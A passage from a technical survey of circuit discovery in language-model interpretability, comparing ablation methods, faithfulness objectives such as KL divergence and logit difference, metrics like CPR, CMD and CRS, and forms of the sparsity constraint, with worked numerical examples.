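The difference between the methods is easy to see in a model with a known mechanism. Tracr compiles short programs into the weights of tiny transformers. One program reads a list of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For the list y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

In a simplified version of the compiled model, an MLP layer marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, and an attention head averages these marks. The head can attend to the whole list, so it needs the position of each letter to leave out the later ones. It receives the marks through an edge from the MLP layer and the positions through an edge from the embedding. In this example, the corrupted list is z, w, w, y, x, and its answers are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1/5.

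| Ablated edge | Output under zero ablation | Output under interchange ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 | 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 |
| Marks, from the MLP layer | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1/5 |
| Positions, from the embedding | 2/5, 2/5, 2/5, 2/5, 2/5 | 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 |

Zero ablation of the edge removes the positions, so the head attends equally to all five letters and outputs 2/5 everywhere. The edge is therefore vital under zero ablation. Interchange ablation changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both lists and the edge carries the same information for each.

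Miller and colleagues use this edge to explain a puzzling result. Conmy and colleagues had tested ACDC on two compiled models, the one above and one that reverses a list, and on circuits that researchers had found by hand. They scored how well ACDC separated the known circuit's edges from all others across a range of thresholds. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

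| Task | Corrupted activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "x" (compiled) | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Reversing a list (compiled) | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Indirect objects | 0.869 | 0.539 |

For the compiled models, Conmy and colleagues counted an edge as correct if the model needs it under zero ablation. A search with corrupted activations will discard some of those edges because the model doesn't need them under that kind of ablation. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuits as the edges needed under interchange ablation, ACDC and two other search algorithms, which they had adapted to work on edges, all recovered them perfectly. The same explanation fits the three tasks with hand-made circuits, where ACDC did better with corrupted activations, since the researchers who found those circuits had used activations from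 other prompts. Low scores on such tests, which Bhaskar and colleagues also ran on compiled models, may therefore reflect a mismatch between two definitions of removal rather than a poor search.

Replacing activations with zeros can sometimes give better results on trained models. Conmy and colleagues searched for circuits that continue repeated sequences in a two-layer model, and the circuits they found using zeros generally matched the full model more closely. They suggest that zeros may do more to disrupt components that work against the task.

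### What the corrupted prompt leaves out

If a part has the same activation on both prompts, interchanging it in an otherwise intact run has no effect, so the search can drop it. A circuit found by interchange ablation therefore explains how the model responds to the difference between the prompts, and leaves out parts that do the same work on both. In the greater-than task, both prompts should be completed with a two-digit number, so the circuit need not include the parts that make the model produce a number. To find those parts, a researcher would need a corrupted prompt that should be completed with some other kind of word.

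When Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on compiled models, they gave the corrupted inputs random positional embeddings, because otherwise ACDC found none of the parts that depend only on position.

A small change to the corrupted prompt can change the task. Mueller and colleagues note that if the prompt replaces one of the names with a random name, the circuit has to account for the model's preference for the recipient over a random name, not for how it produces the recipient's name in the first place. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the indirect-object circuit to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for those who take that decision as given. A reader of their online summary objected that a mean over ordinary web text would remove the decision just as well as zeros, and they agreed. The kind of ablation matters less here than which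 information the replacement preserves.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson start from the question of how well the model could have done without a component. To answer it, they replace the component's activation with a single constant, the same for every prompt, chosen to keep the output as close as possible to the full model's:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x), M(x)\big).$$

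Here $M_a$ is the model with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between two outputs, such as their KL divergence. In practice, $a$ starts at the mean and is improved by gradient descent.

No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage than the optimal constant $a^*$. Let $g(a)$ be the expected damage from replacing the activation with a constant $a$, so that $a^*$ minimizes $g$. Zero and mean ablation each use a constant, so their damage is at least $g(a^*)$. Drawing the activation from a random prompt gives an average of $g(a)$ over many values of $a$, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum. The optimal constant also carries no information about the prompt, so any damage beyond $g(a^*)$ must come from spoofing. The proof does not cover paired corrupted prompts, because their activations depend on the clean prompt.

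Most other ablation methods did much more damage than optimal ablation. For the median component of GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as substituting activations from random prompts and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. It did 88.9% as much damage as using paired prompts, so a well-made corrupted prompt causes little extra damage for single components. The gap between optimal ablation and paired prompts was wider for whole circuits. At 1,000 edges, the best circuits under optimal ablation had a KL divergence 32% lower than the best under paired prompts, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under random prompts.

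Li and Janson also compared the hand-made circuit for indirect objects with circuits found by optimisation. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a divergence only 29% lower than the hand-made one. Under the other methods, optimised circuits with fewer edges had a divergence 84–85% lower. Li and Janson take this as a sign that the other methods penalise good circuits for the effects of spoofing. That argument is persuasive only if the hand-made circuit is close to right.

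The least damaging constant could artificially help the model by activating mechanisms it does not normally use. Li and Janson acknowledge this, but they think a model is unlikely to have many spare mechanisms for a complex task. The indirect-object task gives some reason for doubt, since GPT-2 Small has backup name movers that take over when the usual ones fail.

Computation is another obstacle, because the best constants depend on which other parts are missing, and a method like ACDC would have to retrain them for every candidate circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained them once, using less computation, and used them to search for an indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small. On their measure of distance from the full model, where 0 is best, the resulting circuits scored 0.30, compared with 0.29 for circuits found using means and 0.03 for those found using corrupted prompts. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B,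 a somewhat larger model, the three scores were nearly equal. All the tests used corrupted prompts, which, as Mueller and colleagues point out, favoured circuits found the same way.

### Six choices and their effect on the score

The replacement value is one of six choices that, according to Miller and colleagues, define an ablation. They compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices. Two of the seven illustrate the differences:

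| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues | Conmy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | layers, heads, neurons, features | heads | heads and MLP layers |
| Part replaced | node, edge or whole path | nodes in the test, paths in the search | edges |
| Value | zero, noise, mean or another prompt | mean | corrupted prompt |
| Token positions | all, or only those specified | specified | all |
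| Direction | remove clean information or restore it | remove | remove |
| Set | the circuit or everything outside it | outside | outside |

One way to corrupt a prompt is to add noise, meaning random numbers, to its token vectors. Zhang and Nanda found tentative evidence that some kinds of corruption make the model behave abnormally, and they recommend swapping tokens instead of adding noise.

An experimenter can insert corrupted activations into a run on the clean prompt to find what breaks the behaviour, or insert clean activations into a run on the corrupted prompt to find what restores it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* calls these noising and denoising. The two can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, corrupting one doesn't break the behaviour, even though restoring one is enough to recover it. When an experimenter tests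 a whole circuit by denoising, Miller and colleagues point out that the restored activations can also reach later nodes through edges outside the circuit. Running the clean prompt and corrupting every edge outside the circuit blocks those routes.

They then varied the method used to test the indirect-object circuit. Under the original method, the circuit had reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. Ablating edges instead of nodes made the largest change, raising the average to nearly 150%, so the isolated circuit favoured the right name by a much wider margin than the full model does. Ablating only nodes had left in connections that the circuit excludes, such as those from previous token heads to name movers. The edge test matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis most closely, so the overshoot is evidence against that hypothesis.

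In other cases, the more lenient node test has masked failures. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, searched for circuits that copy a token from earlier in a sequence. Keeping every outgoing edge of the circuit's nodes, rather than only the selected edges, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Smaller choices also affected the indirect-object score. It fell when Miller and colleagues ablated at every token position, and when they used activations from single three-name prompts instead of means, although the latter difference was not statistically significant for edges. It rose as they averaged over more prompts, and about four were enough to reproduce the 87%. They suspect that a mean over so few prompts still pushes the model towards particular wrong names. The score was higher on prompts that mention the subject first than on those that mention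 the recipient first.

Even the order of averaging and dividing affected the score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit has 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives substantially higher scores for their circuit. The average also hides wide variation between prompts. On some prompts the circuit recovered more than 10,000% of the logit difference, which can happen when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits.

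Miller and colleagues found similar shifts in two other circuits. The docstring circuit had originally matched the full model, with 58% correct answers against 56%, in a test that replaced nodes with activations from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues replaced edges instead, mean activations gave much higher scores than activations from other prompts. The other circuit, in the model Pythia 2.8B, retrieves which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Its accuracy dropped to zero when they replaced means with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. With everything ablated, means give chance accuracy, about 33%, whereas the other athlete's activations push the model towards a wrong sport. These results do not refute the original study, which sought the place where the model retrieves the fact, because ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance under both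 methods.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone specifies the ablation and the metric. Geng and colleagues found that the choice can even reverse which of two circuits scores higher. A circuit with few edges may also work only under the ablation used to find it. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, found its circuits with interchange ablation and retested some with mean ablation. Accuracy fell to 0.00 for two docstring circuits, in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but was still 0.92 for one in Llama-3.2-1B. Circuits from the original models that still worked under a different ablation generally kept most of the graph.

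## The objective: how agreement with the full model is measured

Once a researcher has chosen an ablation, every candidate circuit yields a probability distribution over the next token. To search for a good circuit, the researcher also needs a number for how far this distribution is from the full model's. Bhaskar and colleagues put the whole problem in one line:

$$\arg\min_{C}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde x)\sim T}\Big[D\big(p_G(y\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_C(y\mid x,\tilde x)\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 1-\frac{|C|}{|G|}\ge c.$$

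The average is over pairs of a clean prompt $x$ and a corrupted prompt $\tilde x$ from the task $T$. The full model's distribution is $p_G$. The circuit's distribution $p_C$ depends on both prompts, because activations from $\tilde x$ replace those on the missing edges. The condition on the right requires the circuit to omit at least a fraction $c$ of the edges. $D$ can be any measure of discrepancy, but Bhaskar and colleagues use the KL divergence, as Conmy and colleagues did for ACDC.

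The target in this formula is the full model's own output, including its mistakes, rather than the right answer. GPT-2 Small gives the correct name an average probability of 49% on the indirect-object task, so a circuit that gave it 99% would be better at the task but a worse description of the model. If a researcher minimised $-\log p_C(\text{right answer})$ instead, the ideal circuit would give the right name a probability of 1 on every prompt, even on the 0.7% where the model gives the wrong name a higher probability, and the search could discard any component that lowers the right name's probability. That objective may suit someone who wants a small model for one task, but not someone who wants to know why the full model fails.

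### The order of the two distributions

The KL divergence weights each token by its probability under the first distribution, so the order of the full model and the circuit matters. Suppose the full model gives Mary and John 0.5 each, while a circuit gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The divergence is 1.61 with the full model first and 0.64 with the circuit first. As the circuit's probability for John approaches zero, the first figure grows without limit, but the second never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69. Bhaskar and colleagues put the full model first, which penalizes a circuit most for assigning very little probability to an answer that the full model finds likely. Any probability the circuit gives to tokens that are nearly impossible under the full model raises the divergence only indirectly, by leaving less for likelier tokens.

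Bhaskar and colleagues also use 0.69 as a reference point. If the full model is certain of the right name, a circuit that gives each of the two names equal probability has a divergence of 0.69 from it, so a circuit with a higher value may be worse than guessing.

Measured agreement also depends on which tokens are compared. For the greater-than task, Bhaskar and colleagues compare only the probabilities of the hundred two-digit numbers, so the circuit does not have to reproduce the model's tendency to output a number. For the other tasks, they compare probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

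### KL divergence against logit difference

Suppose the full model gives the right name a probability of 0.6, the wrong name 0.2 and everything else 0.2. A circuit moves 0.4 of the probability from the two names to the other tokens, in proportion, which leaves 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The logit difference stays at $\log 3$, or 1.10, but the KL divergence is

$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.3}+0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.1}+0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.6}=0.416+0.139-0.220\approx 0.33.$$

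The unit is the nat, because the logarithms are natural.

When the full model gives most of its probability to some other word, a circuit can have a low KL divergence and still reverse the ranking of the two names, which is what the task tests. Suppose the model gives the right name a probability of 0.03 and the wrong name 0.01. A circuit that swaps these two values and changes nothing else has a KL divergence of only 0.02, but its logit difference is −1.10 instead of 1.10.

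Logit difference is the better measure for studying how the model chooses between two answers, taking as given that it will output a name. It also registers partial effects that are too small to change the answer, as *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out. And because it is nearly a sum of the components' direct contributions, researchers can attribute shares of it to individual heads. KL divergence is better for testing whether the circuit reproduces what the model does on these prompts. It is never negative, so errors on different prompts cannot cancel in an average, as they do when some logit differences are too high and others too low.

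An average logit difference can also hide failures on many individual prompts. One very small pronoun circuit that Bhaskar and colleagues found has a mean logit difference of 0.97, which corresponds to odds of about 2.6 to 1 for the right pronoun, but its accuracy is only 55%.

The best measure for recovering circuits that people had found by hand varies by task. Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC did worse on the indirect-object task when it searched by logit difference, but did well on the docstring task when it used a metric specific to that task. Mueller and colleagues use logit difference in their MIB benchmark, but concede that no metric is perfect and that the choice of metric helps define the task.

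Some task metrics also reward shortcuts. In the greater-than task, a circuit can get a high probability difference by always predicting 99. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore added a version that compares only the ten years after the start year with the ten years before it. Haider and colleagues wanted to block the same shortcut, but their formula compares years more than ten after the start year with years more than ten before it. A circuit that always predicted 99 would still get the maximum score for most start years.

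### Mixed objectives

Haider and colleagues train their circuits to match the full model and to get the answer right. In slightly simplified notation, they minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)+\max\big(0,\;\mu-(z_r-z_{r'})\big)\Big]+\lambda\sum_i L_0(i),$$

where $P$ is the full model's distribution, $Q$ the circuit's, and $z_r$ and $z_{r'}$ the circuit's logits for the right and wrong answers. The final sum estimates how many nodes remain, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. The middle term is a margin loss. It is zero once the right answer leads by at least $\mu$, and below that it grows by one for every unit of missing lead.

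The margin term does not depend on the full model. If $\mu$ is 3 and the model's own logit difference on some prompt is 1, a perfect copy of the model incurs a loss of 2. The KL term cannot offset the margin term, because its gradient with respect to the logit of a token $t$ is $Q(t)-P(t)$, a difference of two probabilities, whose size cannot exceed 1. The margin term pushes the right answer's logit up and the wrong answer's down, each with a gradient of size exactly 1. A circuit that could set its logits freely would therefore always raise its logit difference to $\mu$. A real circuit can only keep or ablate parts of the model, which limits the distortion. The margin term does not penalise a faithful copy on prompts where the model's logit difference exceeds $\mu$, so the distortion is greatest where that difference is small or negative.

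Haider and colleagues' results for GPT-2 Small fit this account. They compared their circuits with those from Bhaskar and colleagues' method, which has no margin term, and from DiscoGP, which prunes individual weights as well as edges and uses zero ablation.

| Task | Method | KL divergence | Logit difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | Bhaskar and colleagues | 0.169 | 3.62 | 95.2% |
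| Indirect objects | Haider and colleagues | 0.466 | 5.01 | 95.8% |
| Indirect objects | DiscoGP | 6.687 | 8.75 | 93.1% |
| Pronouns | Bhaskar and colleagues | 0.070 | 3.98 | 98.8% |
| Pronouns | Haider and colleagues | 0.337 | 4.74 | 98.4% |
| Pronouns | DiscoGP | 5.090 | 5.38 | 95.2% |

On both tasks, the circuits with larger logit differences match the full model less closely. DiscoGP's indirect-object circuit ranks the right name above the wrong one on 93% of prompts, yet its output distribution is very different from the full model's. The margin term may explain why Haider and colleagues' circuits have larger logit differences than those of Bhaskar and colleagues. But the circuits also differ in size and in how they define a node, and Haider and colleagues report no run without the margin term to isolate its effect. On the greater-than task, the two methods scored almost the same on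 both measures.

### Overshoot

A circuit overshoots when it favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, usually because the search has cut components that work against that answer. The indirect-object circuit has two such components, attention heads called negative name movers. When Wang and colleagues patched either head's direct path to the output, the logit difference rose considerably.

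Suppose the name movers contribute 5 to the logit difference between Mary and John, and the negative name movers contribute −2, for a total of 3. If an ablation sets the negative heads' contribution to zero, the logit difference rises to 5. Replacing their outputs with those from a corrupted prompt whose right answer is John can raise it further, because on that prompt the negative heads lower John's logit relative to Mary's. If they are equally strong on both prompts, their contribution changes from −2 to +2, and the logit difference reaches 7.

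KL divergence penalises any departure from the full model's output distribution, including overshoot. If the full model again gives the right name 0.6, the wrong name 0.2 and everything else 0.2, a circuit that gives them 0.9, 0.02 and 0.08 has a logit difference of 3.81, compared with the full model's 1.10. Its KL divergence is 0.40, slightly worse than that of the circuit that moved 0.4 of the probability to other tokens.

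Haider and colleagues first describe circuit discovery as a search for the smallest subgraph whose task loss exceeds the full model's by no more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. This criterion is one-sided, so if the loss measures only task performance, any circuit that outperforms the model passes. In a later experiment, they removed further edges from one of their indirect-object circuits. The circuit became worse at the task, with its logit difference falling from 7.92 to 6.45 and its accuracy from 98.4% to 96.1%, but it matched the model slightly better, with its KL divergence falling from 0.644 to 0.626.

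Whether overshoot is a fault depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two goals: finding the parts that help with a task, and finding all the parts that affect it, including those that hurt performance. A circuit without the negative name movers can meet the first goal but not the second.

### Sufficiency, necessity and specificity

Measuring KL divergence or logit difference on an isolated circuit tests whether the circuit is sufficient to produce the behaviour with the rest of the model ablated. It does not show whether the circuit is necessary to the full model. To test that, researchers ablate the circuit and leave the rest intact.

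Let $m(S)$ be the average logit difference when only the parts in $S$ keep their clean activations. Then $m(G)$ is the full model's value, $m(\varnothing)$ is the value with everything ablated, and $\Delta=m(G)-m(\varnothing)$ is the difference between them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures faithfulness and completeness on this scale. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) adds measures of necessity and specificity, called kill and net.

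| Measure | Formula | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\big(m(C)-m(\varnothing)\big)/\Delta$ | 1 |
| Completeness | $\big(m(G\setminus C)-m(\varnothing)\big)/\Delta$ | 0 |
| Kill | $\big(m(G)-m(G\setminus C)\big)/\Delta$ | 1 |
| Net | $\min\{1,\mathrm{Kill}\}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max\{0,\mathrm{Kill}_j\}$ | 1 |

Under the same ablation, kill is simply one minus completeness, so the two papers measure the same thing on opposite scales.

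In a model with two relevant heads, a circuit can be sufficient but not necessary, or the reverse. If either head alone is enough for the right answer, a circuit with just one of them has a faithfulness of 1 and a kill score of 0, because the other head still produces the right answer when the circuit is removed. If the model needs both heads, the same circuit has a faithfulness of 0 and a kill score of 1. In both cases, only the circuit with both heads scores 1 on both measures.

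Wang and colleagues use "completeness" for their stricter test of removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model. It requires that, for every set $K$ of nodes in the circuit,

$$\big|\,m(C\setminus K)-m(G\setminus K)\,\big|$$

stays small. If $K$ is the whole circuit, the expression becomes $|m(\varnothing)-m(G\setminus C)|$, which is the completeness score in the table before division by $\Delta$. That score therefore checks just one of the many removals that Wang and colleagues' criterion covers.

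Bhaskar and colleagues also tested single edges. They removed each edge of a circuit, first from the full model and then from the circuit, and measured the KL divergence from the intact model both times. Edges that mattered in the full model also mattered in the circuit, and the two effects were almost linearly related. But some edges that made no difference in the full model made a small difference in the circuit. One likely reason is that the circuit lacks the backup components that compensate for an edge's removal in the full model.

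Backup heads can also distort a test of necessity. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored parts of the indirect-object circuit by the effect of ablating them, the backup name movers scored 0.74 and the ordinary name movers only 0.14, because the backups compensated when the ordinary ones were ablated. They then held some later components at their clean values so that those components could not respond to the ablation. Averaged over many such choices of components, the scores were 1.16 for the ordinary name movers and 0.60 for the backups, which fits their normal roles much better.

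A high kill score may only mean that the circuit contains parts nearly every task depends on. The net score therefore subtracts the average damage to $n$ other tasks from the kill score. If ablating a circuit causes damage of 0.9 on its own task and 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.3 on four others, the negative value counts as zero, so the average damage to the other tasks is 0.4 and the net score is 0.5. In Qwen3-1.7B, a gradient-based scoring method matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three because it kept selecting the same heads for different tasks.

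Net is meaningful only relative to the chosen comparison tasks, and it can penalise a correct circuit. For example, GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit contains induction heads, so removing it should also damage the model's ability to continue repeated sequences, which one of the comparison tasks tests.

The choice between sufficiency and necessity also affects which circuits a search finds. *Matryoshka Attribution* trains its ranking of components by ablating everything outside the circuit, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues usually train theirs by ablating the circuit itself. Across fifteen model-task combinations, the first method scored higher on faithfulness in eight, but the second scored higher on kill in twelve and on net in thirteen.

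### Scores for a whole range of circuit sizes

Most search methods rank the parts of a model, and the researcher then decides how many to keep. Mueller and colleagues wanted to compare methods without depending on this decision, so they measure faithfulness at many sizes and compute areas from the resulting curve. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) are

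$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk.$$

Mueller and colleagues test ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model, and join the points with straight lines. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rises with every gain in the logit difference and has no upper limit, so it suits finding parts that promote the behaviour. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is zero only if the circuit matches the model at every size. It penalises exceeding the model's performance as well as falling short of it, so it suits explaining everything the model does on the task. As one would expect, they found that a method trained to preserve the model's output was more competitive on CMD than on CPR.

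*Matryoshka Attribution* identifies two weaknesses in CPR. Overshoot at some circuit sizes can make up for failure at others, and circuits can score higher by overshooting the model than by matching it. The paper's method led MIB's leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Circuits that matched the model's behaviour exactly at every size would score only 1, so the leading circuits must have had logit differences several times as large as the model's.

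CPR's other weakness is that it mostly measures large circuits. Half of the score comes from circuits with 50–100% of the edges, and less than 1% comes from circuits with 0.1–1%. A random ranking whose faithfulness stays near 0 up to half the model and then rises to 1 would get a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75. Mueller and colleagues measured about the same CMD for random circuits on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. CMD therefore has the same bias towards large circuits.

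Two newer scores average over the logarithm of circuit size, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%. Compactness, from *Matryoshka Attribution*, replaces faithfulness with the share $A(k)$ of prompts on which a circuit of size $k$ gives the clean prompt's answer a higher logit than the corrupted prompt's answer:

$$\mathrm{Compactness}=\frac{1}{\log k_n-\log k_1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\big(\log k_{i+1}-\log k_i\big)\,\frac{A(k_i)+A(k_{i+1})}{2}.$$

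The circuit recognition score (CRS) of Vaidyanathan and colleagues can summarise a curve $h$ of faithfulness, kill or net:

$$\mathrm{CRS}(h)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\min\{1,h(\ell_j)\}}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $\ell_j$ are the tested sizes and each weight $w_j$ is the spacing between sizes on a logarithmic scale.

| Score | Quantity averaged | Sizes that count most | Effect of overshoot | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
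| CPR | faithfulness | large | raises the score | no limit |
| CMD | distance of faithfulness from 1 | large | worsens the score | 0 |
| Compactness | share of prompts with the right preference | all orders of magnitude equally | none | 1 |
| CRS | faithfulness, kill or net, capped at 1 | all orders of magnitude equally | none | 1 |

The choice of score can change which method ranks higher. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare two faithfulness curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. One rises from the smallest circuits onwards, while the other stays at zero until the circuit contains about 1% of the candidate parts and then overshoots.

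| Curve | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) | CRS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early rise | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Late rise with overshoot | 1.01 | 0.05 | 0.59 |

The late curve scores slightly better on CPR and CMD, because both curves are close to 1 over most of the linear scale. The early curve scores clearly better on CRS, so CRS suits a researcher who wants a circuit small enough to study by hand. But because of the cap at 1, CRS cannot distinguish a circuit that matches the model from one that triples the model's logit difference. On MIB's twelve combinations of model and task, the circuits from *Matryoshka Attribution* had a higher CRS for faithfulness than those of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, but a worse average CMD (about 0.92, compared with 0.24).

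## The sparsity constraint: how small a circuit must be

Every circuit search has to balance agreement with the full model against circuit size. A search that only maximized agreement could keep every edge, because the complete graph has a KL divergence of zero from the full model. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, call the whole network a trivial sufficient circuit. Minimizing size alone would select the empty circuit.

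### Three forms of the constraint

Let $D(C)$ be the divergence of circuit $C$ from the full model and $|C|$ the number of parts it keeps. A researcher can limit the size and minimise the divergence, limit the divergence and minimise the size, or minimise a weighted sum:

$$\text{Fixed size:}\quad \min_C\; D(C)\quad\text{subject to } |C|\le k$$

$$\text{Fixed tolerance:}\quad \min_C\; |C|\quad\text{subject to } D(C)\le\varepsilon$$

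$$\text{Weighted sum:}\quad \min_C\; D(C)+\lambda|C|$$

Bhaskar and colleagues' objective has the first form, because omitting at least a fraction $c$ of the edges means keeping at most $(1-c)|G|$ of them. Haider and colleagues state the problem in the second form but train their circuits with the third. In a weighted sum, each part kept adds a penalty of $\lambda$, so a part is worth keeping only if it lowers the divergence by more than $\lambda$.

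These forms can select different circuits. Suppose a model has only three candidates:

| Size | Divergence | Sum at λ = 0.02 | Sum at λ = 0.045 | Sum at λ = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.45 | 1.80 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 1.10 | 1.60 | 2.30 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 1.45 | 2.50 |

A size limit of 20 or a tolerance of 0.7 selects the middle circuit, but no penalty weight does. The middle circuit beats the smallest only if the penalty on its ten extra parts is less than the 0.3 improvement they bring, which requires $\lambda<0.03$. It beats the largest only if the penalty on the next ten parts would exceed their improvement of 0.6, which requires $\lambda>0.06$. As $\lambda$ rises past 0.045, the selected circuit therefore changes from 30 parts directly to 10. Trying many penalty weights without finding a 20-part circuit does not show that the model lacks one.

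A circuit that minimises the weighted sum of divergence and size also has the lowest divergence possible at its size, because a circuit no larger than it with a lower divergence would have a lower sum.

Hard limits have a weakness too, because they exclude circuits that only narrowly miss them. A size limit of 29 parts also selects the middle circuit, although allowing one more part would cut the divergence from 0.7 to 0.1. A divergence tolerance of 0.69 selects the largest circuit, although raising it to 0.7 would allow a circuit with ten fewer parts.

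### The settings that users choose

Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the importance of every edge, then keeps the $k$ edges with the highest scores, which fixes the circuit's size exactly. But these edges may not form the best circuit of $k$ edges because, as Bhaskar and colleagues point out, the scores don't account for which other edges are present.

Bhaskar and colleagues enforce a target sparsity with a penalty that adjusts during training. They advise setting the target above 1, because runs usually end slightly below the target. No circuit can be that sparse, but the higher target pushes the search towards sparser circuits.

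ACDC's threshold $\tau$ works more like a penalty weight than a tolerance. ACDC removes an edge if the removal raises the divergence by less than $\tau$, which is exactly when the removal lowers $D(C)+\tau|C|$. The threshold does not limit the total increase in divergence. A thousand removals that each add 0.0005 all fall below a threshold of 0.001, but together they add 0.5.

With a penalty or a target, a researcher who wants circuits of several sizes has to train a new mask for each. *Matryoshka Attribution* instead draws a new size limit at random at every training step, which trains one set of scores to work for all sizes. The scores form a ranking, so the circuit of 20 parts always contains the circuit of 10. Covering the same range of sizes with either of two penalty-based methods took about 50 times as much compute. Nesting can rule out the best circuit at some sizes, because the best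 single part may not belong to the best pair. This probably matters little in practice, since the penalty-based methods don't require nesting and still produced nearly nested circuits.

### What to count

Size can mean the number of edges, nodes, neurons or weights, and a circuit can be small by one count and large by another. In their comparison with two other methods on the indirect-object task, Haider and colleagues also measured the share of whole units that each method removed:

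| Method | Prunes | Heads removed | MLP layers removed | MLP neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskar and colleagues | mainly edges | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| DiscoGP | edges and weights | 59% | 0% | 0% |
| Haider and colleagues | layers, heads and neurons | 76% | 50% | 74% |

The comparison favours methods that prune nodes, because an edge method gets no credit for reducing a layer to a single connection. But it shows why a circuit with sparse weights can still include many neurons. A neuron stays active unless a method removes all its incoming weights, and each MLP neuron in GPT-2 Small has 768 of them. Removing 767 from every neuron in a layer would give that layer a weight sparsity of 99.9% but leave every neuron active.

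The effect of a penalty weight also depends on what counts as a node. At $\lambda=0.001$, removing an attention head counted as one node lowers the penalty by 0.001, while removing all 3,072 neurons of an MLP layer, each counted as a node, lowers it by about 3. Haider and colleagues therefore use separate penalties for different levels of granularity.

Circuits with the same percentage sparsity can differ greatly in absolute size. At 99.9% sparsity, a circuit has 32 edges in GPT-2 Small but 3,873 in CodeLlama-13B. Bhaskar and colleagues searched the larger model for circuits that evaluate Boolean expressions such as "(not False) and False". For prompts with an instruction, they found a circuit with 1,041 edges and 79.25% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. For prompts with three worked examples, the circuit had 1,464 edges and 87.25% accuracy, compared with 89.25% for the full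 model.

For a person reading a circuit, the number of edges left matters more than the share removed. The two CodeLlama circuits have sparsities of 99.97% and 99.96%, yet the smaller one has exactly as many edges as Conmy and colleagues' version of the hand-made indirect-object circuit, which makes up 3% of GPT-2 Small. Bhaskar and colleagues examined only a small region of the CodeLlama circuits and concede that circuits with hundreds of edges remain hard to interpret.

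### The smallest circuit and a circuit with nothing to spare

Adolfi and colleagues distinguish a minimal circuit, which stops working if any part is removed, from a circuit of minimum size, which is the smallest that works. Suppose a model gives the right output if part A works, or if parts B and C both work. A search that removes one part at a time and starts with A can drop it, because B and C still suffice. It must then keep both B and C, so it ends with a circuit of two parts. A search that starts with B can drop B and then C, leaving only A. Both circuits are minimal, but only the one-part circuit has minimum size.

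*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four standards for how small a circuit must be. It illustrates them with a network that combines six parts by XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The first part, $v_1$, passes on the input $x_2$. Parts $v_2$ and $v_3$ both pass on $x_1$, parts $v_4$ and $v_5$ both compute $x_1\oplus x_2$, and $v_6$ is always 0. The identical pairs cancel, so the network outputs $x_2$. A part left out of the circuit contributes 0.

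| Standard | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
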